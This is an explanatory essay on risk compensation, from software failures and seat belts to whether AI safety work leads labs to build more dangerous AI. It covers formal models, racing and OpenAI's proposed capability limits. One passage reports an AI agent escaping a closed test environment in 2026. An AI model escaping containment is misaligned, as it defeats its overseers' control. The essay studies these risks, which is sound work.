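In the late 1960s about 30% of large software projects failed, and engineers hoped that better methods would lower that figure. According to *Secure Systems Development*, about 30% still fail, but the failures are much bigger. Better tools, such as programming languages that hide the details of the machine, let engineers get further up the "complexity mountain" before they fall off. Anderson argues that managers' appetite for risk sets the failure rate, so when tools improve, managers commission more ambitious systems instead of safer ones.

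This resembles Wilde's claim that better roads lower the accident rate per kilometre but not per hour. If projects have grown and the same share of them still fail, engineers have fewer failures per million lines of code they deliver, so the tools have been useful.

The 30% is a round figure, and a steady rate could have other causes. The same chapter cites a study by Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, who blamed most large software disasters on a failure to understand what the system was supposed to do. Anderson uses the millennium bug to support their explanation. Many old programs stored years as two digits and needed repair before 2000, and people who knew how often big projects failed predicted chaos. Yet there were no reports of serious failures. Everyone knew that the repaired systems had to do exactly what they had done before. The outcome fits the explanation given by Curtis and his colleagues,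 but it also fits the risk thermostat, because managers could not use their better tools to make the job more ambitious.

"Appetite for risk" may also misdescribe what drives managers. Anderson notes that the ministers and officials who order a large public computer system don't expect to be around when it arrives seven years later. Like Adams's truck driver, they are taking a risk whose consequences will fall mostly on other people.

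Google's reliability engineers have deliberately built a risk thermostat. They choose a target for how often a service should work, say 99.9% of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1%, nearly nine hours a year, as an "error budget". If accidental failures don't use up the budget, the engineers use the rest on upgrades and experiments, so they fully compensate for any extra reliability. They do this because users whose own internet connections fail more often than the target allows wouldn't notice a more reliable service. Their method avoids the circularity that troubled Adams's model, because the engineers write down the target before anything fails and nobody has to infer it from the failures.

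### Seat belts and attackers

In the first edition, Anderson reports that Adams "established" that seat belt laws save no lives and only transfer deaths from car occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. Adams argued for this, but most of the evidence is against it. Anderson was still repeating the claim in 2020. By then he had drawn the practical lesson that engineers should test a protective measure in conditions as realistic as possible. That advice is sound however much drivers compensate, because a laboratory test that holds people's behaviour fixed will give the wrong answer if they respond at all.

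The bigger difficulty is that security engineers, unlike road engineers, face opponents who adapt. *Secure Systems Development* explains that safety engineers deal with random failures, while security engineers assume an opponent who will make components fail at the worst possible moment. A straightened bend stays straight even if drivers speed up, but a fraudster whose method stops working looks for another method or another victim. Losses can therefore return to their old level even if the defenders remain just as careful.

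When a company fixes a software flaw, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then use it against customers who haven't installed the fix. Those customers are then in more danger than before the fix was released, although they have done nothing differently.

Evans's feedback formula can't distinguish staff relaxing from criminals improving. If a new control should cut losses from 10 to 6 but they only fall to 9, *f* is −0.75 in either case. The fraud cycle at the Baby Bells is ambiguous in the same way. There were originally seven of these companies, so fraudsters who attacked one a year, returning with new techniques, would produce a seven-year cycle even if no company ever slackened. To show complacency, Anderson would have needed records of what the companies did between attacks, such as how many fraud investigators they employed.

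### Tests on computer users

In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) tested how much they would have to pay people to run an unknown program. They advertised the job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and raised the payment each week, from one cent to a dollar. The program was harmless, but users could not know that. At one cent, 22% of those who viewed the task ran the program, and at a dollar 43% did. People attracted by the higher payments rated such programs as more dangerous and were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. This supports one part of Adams's model, that people take more risk when the rewards are greater.

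The program also listed what else was running on each computer. Of the 766 machines with security software, 17.6% had malware (malicious software), compared with 11.6% of the 199 machines without security software. Christin and colleagues suggest that users trusted the software too much and took more risks, and they cite Peltzman. They had also seen workers on a forum vouch for the task partly because antivirus programs didn't flag it.

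But the experiment varied only the payment, so the comparison between protected and unprotected machines shows only a correlation, and a very weak one (0.066, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People may install security software because they have already had an infection. The researchers also identified programs only by name, and they admit that some of the apparent security software was probably malware.

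Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,072 people. Users of paid antivirus software were more likely than others to report having had a security incident in the past year. The difference shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use, which Jardine takes to mean that people learn how much protection they really have. Jardine tried to correct for reverse causation and differences in information, but self-reports are a poor basis for such corrections because antivirus software alerts its users to incidents that other people never notice.

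In *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, Renaud and Warkentin (2017) reviewed the research and found no compelling evidence for the theory in either safety or security. They also doubted that anyone could design an experiment to settle the matter. A realistic test would have to expose people's own data to real attacks, which no ethics board would allow. In a test without that risk, people who know they can't lose anything may behave differently. The target level of risk can't be observed and probably shifts with experience and mood. Workplaces add a further complication because employees may follow security rules to please their employer or avoid punishment.

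Much protection is also invisible. A spam filter that works well gives its users little to respond to, like the hidden beams in Evans's car doors. When people do notice their protection, their response may be harmless or even useful. Renaud and Warkentin cite interviews with people who were more willing to shop online because their bank would refund any fraud.

Most of these objections concern Wilde's theory, with its fixed target. It is easier to test whether people take more risks when they feel protected. Renaud and Warkentin propose comparing the number of successful attacks at two similar organisations, one of which has moved its email to Google and told its staff that Google is better at catching phishing, the fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Counting clicks on the fake messages that got through would be a better measure, because a good filter reduces successful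 attacks even if the staff become careless. Renaud and Warkentin acknowledge that the two organisations would still differ in other ways.

A field experiment inside a single organisation avoids that problem. Hobbensiefken, Balk and colleagues (2025), in *An Organizational Field Experiment on Phishing and Cybersecurity Risk Homeostasis Theory*, divided 400 employees into groups that received security training, regular reports of phishing incidents, both or neither. The reports made employees less likely to fall for phishing at first, but the effect wore off. Wilde would predict this of a measure that changes how much danger people perceive but not how much they accept, though it also happens when people get used to a warning and stop reading it. The experiment varied warnings and training, so it leaves open whether employees click more freely when they trust the filter.

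## Whether AI safety measures encourage riskier AI development

Companies that train powerful AI models decide how capable to make them and when to release them. According to the risk compensation argument, when a given model becomes safer, its developer may build or release something more dangerous. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots more reliable. Developers may then have felt comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise.

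The claim about developers is that a company goes ahead with a system it would have held back at the old level of safety. This is narrower than several worries that sound similar. The same training method may have made models more capable, in which case the research raised the danger directly, without anyone becoming bolder. Competition can push a company to hurry even when nothing has become safer. Users may trust a safer chatbot too much and stop checking its answers, but then the users are compensating, not the developer. A company may also cut its own safety work because outsiders are doing it, which economists call crowding out.

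### A model of a single lab

The argument gets its clearest statement from Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. The post takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI. Its model has one lab and two possible outcomes, survival or a catastrophe that wipes out humanity. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work, *S*. The lab then chooses a level of capability, *C*, which also covers how widely it deploys the system. Its expected benefit is:

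probability of survival × (*C* + *k*)

The lab values catastrophe at zero and life without AI at *k*. Each extra unit of capability, *C*, is worth one unit of benefit to the lab. The probability of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work, *S*.

The lab increases capability until the gain from a little more no longer makes up for the added chance of losing everything. This happens at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. If *k* is zero, the lab compensates fully, adding one unit of capability for each extra unit of safety work, and the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does.

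If *k* is positive, safety work lowers the chance of survival. With *k* = 1, the lab builds nothing at *S* = 1 and survival is certain, but the chance of survival drops to 61% at *S* = 2 and 47% at *S* = 4. Safety work raises the chance only if the lab thinks life without AI is worse than extinction.

Making a technology safer can increase the total number of accidents because more people use it. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Trammell also compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. The new method makes carrots cheaper, so a shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as substitutes will buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work reduces the risk that comes with each gain in capability, and a lab may respond by choosing more capability and a lower chance of survival.

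The result holds only if the lab can always gain a lot by going further. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, more safety work reduced crashes per flight, because flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes. Trammell therefore expects risk to rise at first as safety improves and to fall later. More than full compensation is likely only while fear of an accident keeps people doing far less than they otherwise would. Heroin may be an example. It kills fewer people than alcohol, but if it were only as dangerous as alcohol, many more people might use it and more might die. Trammell thinks compensation is probably partial in most fields, in part because people take time to respond and the risk is lower in the meantime.

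A lab that overestimates its safety doesn't necessarily compensate more. Suppose it always believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. With *k* = 1, the chance of survival is 22% at *S* = 2 and 17% at *S* = 4. Both figures are much lower than for a well-informed lab, but the change from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4 is in the same direction. Compensation grows when the lab overestimates how much *additional* safety work helps, so Trammell prefers measures that work better than they seem to.

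### An example with numbers

An invented example, simpler than Trammell's, shows how a lab and the rest of society can fare differently. A lab picks a capability level *x*. Disaster has probability *x*/*S*, where *S* is the level of safety, and leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the lab keeps the 1 it already has and gains *x* from the new system. Its expected payoff is (1 − *x*/*S*)(1 + *x*), which is highest at *x* = (*S* − 1)/2.

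At *S* = 2 the lab picks *x* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If safety doubled to *S* = 4 and the lab changed nothing, the risk would halve to 12.5%. But at *S* = 4 the lab prefers *x* = 1.5, which raises the risk to 37.5%. In Evans's formula, *f* is −2. The lab's own expected payoff rises from 1.125 to 1.5625. Society has more to lose, so suppose it gets 9 + *x* if there is no disaster. Its expected payoff falls from 7.125 to 6.5625.

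An upper limit on *x* changes the outcome. The limit could come from the law, the technology or a lack of customers for anything more powerful.

| Safety level *S* | Risk with no limit | Risk if *x* can't exceed 1 | Risk if *x* can't exceed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 44% | 12.5% | 6% |

With a limit of 0.5, doubling safety from 2 to 4 halves the risk, as an engineer would predict. With a limit of 1, the risk rises and then falls, as Trammell expects.

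The risk rises because of the 1 in the lab's payoff. It gives the lab something to lose, so the lab is cautious when AI is dangerous and becomes less cautious as AI gets safer. If the payoff were just *x*, the lab would have nothing to lose and would accept a 50% risk at every level of safety.

The example also assumes that safety work reduces the risk of every system by the same proportion. If it halved the risk only for systems up to *x* = 0.5, the lab would stay at 0.5 even without a limit, and the risk would fall to 12.5%. Trammell recommends looking for safety work like this, which reduces the risk from systems a lab would release anyway more than the risk from those it considers too dangerous to release.

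Accepting more risk is sometimes reasonable. If society made the choice itself, it would pick *x* = 0 until *S* passed 9. At *S* = 11 it would pick *x* = 1 and accept a 9% risk of disaster, because it would judge the benefits worth the risk. Society is harmed in the example because a lab with less to lose makes the choice.

### Whether labs are holding back

One reader of Trammell's post objected that developers can only compensate for safety work if they are holding back to begin with. If they are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to give up, and safety work makes everyone safer. Trammell agreed that developers weren't showing much restraint in 2024, but thought this could well change once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

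AI developers have since shown some restraint. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Its rival Anthropic then postponed training its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic did so mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

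A company that waits for better safeguards will presumably start sooner if they are ready sooner, so this kind of restraint leaves room for compensation. But a delay of a couple of months is small, and hardly shows that fear of disaster is keeping these companies far below what they would otherwise build, which Trammell's model requires for safety work to backfire.

The same reader argued that much safety research helps people see how large the risks are. The developer least worried about a danger is the most likely to press ahead, so research that brings developers closer to a common view of the danger could help even where compensation is strong. Trammell welcomed the point. By testing what a model can do, for instance, a lab may learn that its system is dangerous without making a more dangerous one cheaper to build.

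Another reader thought labs and safety researchers mostly disagree about the facts, and doubted that they want different things. Trammell replied that their preferences probably differ too, since some people care mainly about those alive today and others about the far future. In any case, a lab that misjudges the size of the risk by a constant factor still compensates in the same way.

A third objection was that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe, but the formula assigns some risk to any capability above zero. Trammell answered by setting the zero point at the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. The result doesn't depend on the exact curve. If the probability of survival is 1 − *C*²/*S*, so that risk grows very slowly at first, a lab with *k* = 0 still ends up with a two-thirds chance of survival at every level of safety.

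### Racing as a rival explanation

Competition may also lead developers to take large risks when nothing has become safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

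When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe the others caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in development, even if they feel no better protected than before.

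Under risk compensation, a lab takes more risks after a safety improvement, even if it has no competitors. In the Chicago model, firms take more risks when a new competitor arrives. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, the others should slow down too. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development in this model, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it when there are many.

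Racing can also remove the caution that risk compensation depends on. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect the rivals' decisions because it falls on all of them. Such firms would have little reason to speed up when AI became safer, since the danger wasn't slowing them down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result: the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safety improvement that made disaster much less likely could therefore set off a race, which would be risk compensation by a whole industry, driven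 by competition.

### Limits that rise with safeguards

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed to make the link between safety and capability explicit. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. These limits would rise "as confidence in safety, security, and alignment techniques increases" and as human abilities grow (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do.

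Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh if companies do stop when they can't show that their safeguards are good enough, but nothing in the proposal yet forces them to.

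Such a rule could lower the risk, hold it steady or raise it, depending on how fast the limit rises. In the invented example, suppose the limit is 0.5 when *S* = 2, so the risk is 25%, and safety then doubles. If the limit rises to 0.75, the risk falls to about 19%. If the limit also doubles, the risk stays at 25%, and the rule works like Wilde's fixed target. If the limit rises to 1.5, the lab can do all it wanted to do without the rule, and the risk rises to 37.5%. OpenAI's principles allow any of these outcomes, because they don't specify how much risk may remain when safeguards are "sufficient".

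Even if the risk of each step stayed constant, the total risk would grow. If passing each threshold carried a 1% chance of irreversible catastrophe, passing ten would carry a chance of nearly 10%.

Even so, the rule could be safer than having none. In Trammell's model, outsiders do all the safety work and the lab takes advantage of it. Under OpenAI's rule, a company that wanted to build a more capable system would have to develop the safeguards first. Shared limits would also put cautious companies at less of a disadvantage, which OpenAI gives as a reason for having them. It says its own pause in September really hurt its competitive position.

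Because the proposal ties its limits to "confidence," they would respond to perceived safety, as Adams's thermostat does. A convincing but mistaken demonstration of safeguards would raise the limits as much as a sound one.

The companies also need a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer notes that this kind of score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems (Kaplan, 2026). A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

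In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov doesn't assume, limiting perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

### How far labs resemble drivers

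Drivers seemed to compensate most when, among other conditions, they noticed their protection and stood to gain from taking more risk. Both conditions are more likely to hold for AI companies than for most motorists, because a company has to know about a safety technique to use it, and a more capable model can be worth billions of dollars.

However, drivers get far more feedback than AI labs do. A driver who trusts new brakes too much will probably have a few frights before a serious crash, and can read about other people's crashes in the news. Labs can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past ones, because none has happened, and the first might leave nobody to learn from it. The risk of such a catastrophe is a virtual risk in Adams's sense, since experts disagree about it. A lab's sense of danger may therefore depend heavily on its outlook, and a new safety measure could change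 that sense by much more or much less than it changes the real risk.

Labs get feedback from smaller failures, and OpenAI's pause after its agent escaped suggests they sometimes act on it. But small failures may be a poor guide to large ones. A technique that stopped a model from making frequent minor mistakes could make a lab feel much safer while doing little to prevent a rare disaster. The lab would then overestimate the value of additional safety work, the kind of error that increases compensation in Trammell's model.

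Much of the harm from an AI disaster would also fall on people other than the developer, as when Adams's truck hits a cyclist. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the model's developer would be as well protected as the truck driver. Human extinction, however, would kill the developer's staff along with everyone else. Even then, the company would bear only a tiny share of the total loss, whereas it would keep a large share of any profits from taking the risk.

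### The lack of direct measurements

Nobody appears to have directly measured risk compensation by AI developers. Trammell asked readers for estimates from fields that involve a risk of human extinction, and nobody offered one in the comments. Trammell also warns that delays make the effect easy to miss. A researcher who publishes a safety paper and sees no speed-up in releases a month later has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect.

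Comparing a company's behaviour before and after a safety improvement would not show whether the improvement encouraged riskier development, because other things change at the same time. If developers released models faster after adopting reinforcement learning from human feedback, they may have felt safer, but they may also have had more useful models to sell or more competitors to beat.

Records of how companies make decisions would be better evidence. Before finishing a new safeguard, a company could write down which systems it would release with the safeguard and which it would release without it, much as Google's engineers set their error budget before anything fails. Anthropic's postponed training run could be a small test. If the security work finished early and training then began early, the company would have used some of its progress on safety to gain time. Its records would still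 need to show how dangerous it expected the model to be on each date, since an earlier start with better safeguards could carry less risk than the original plan.
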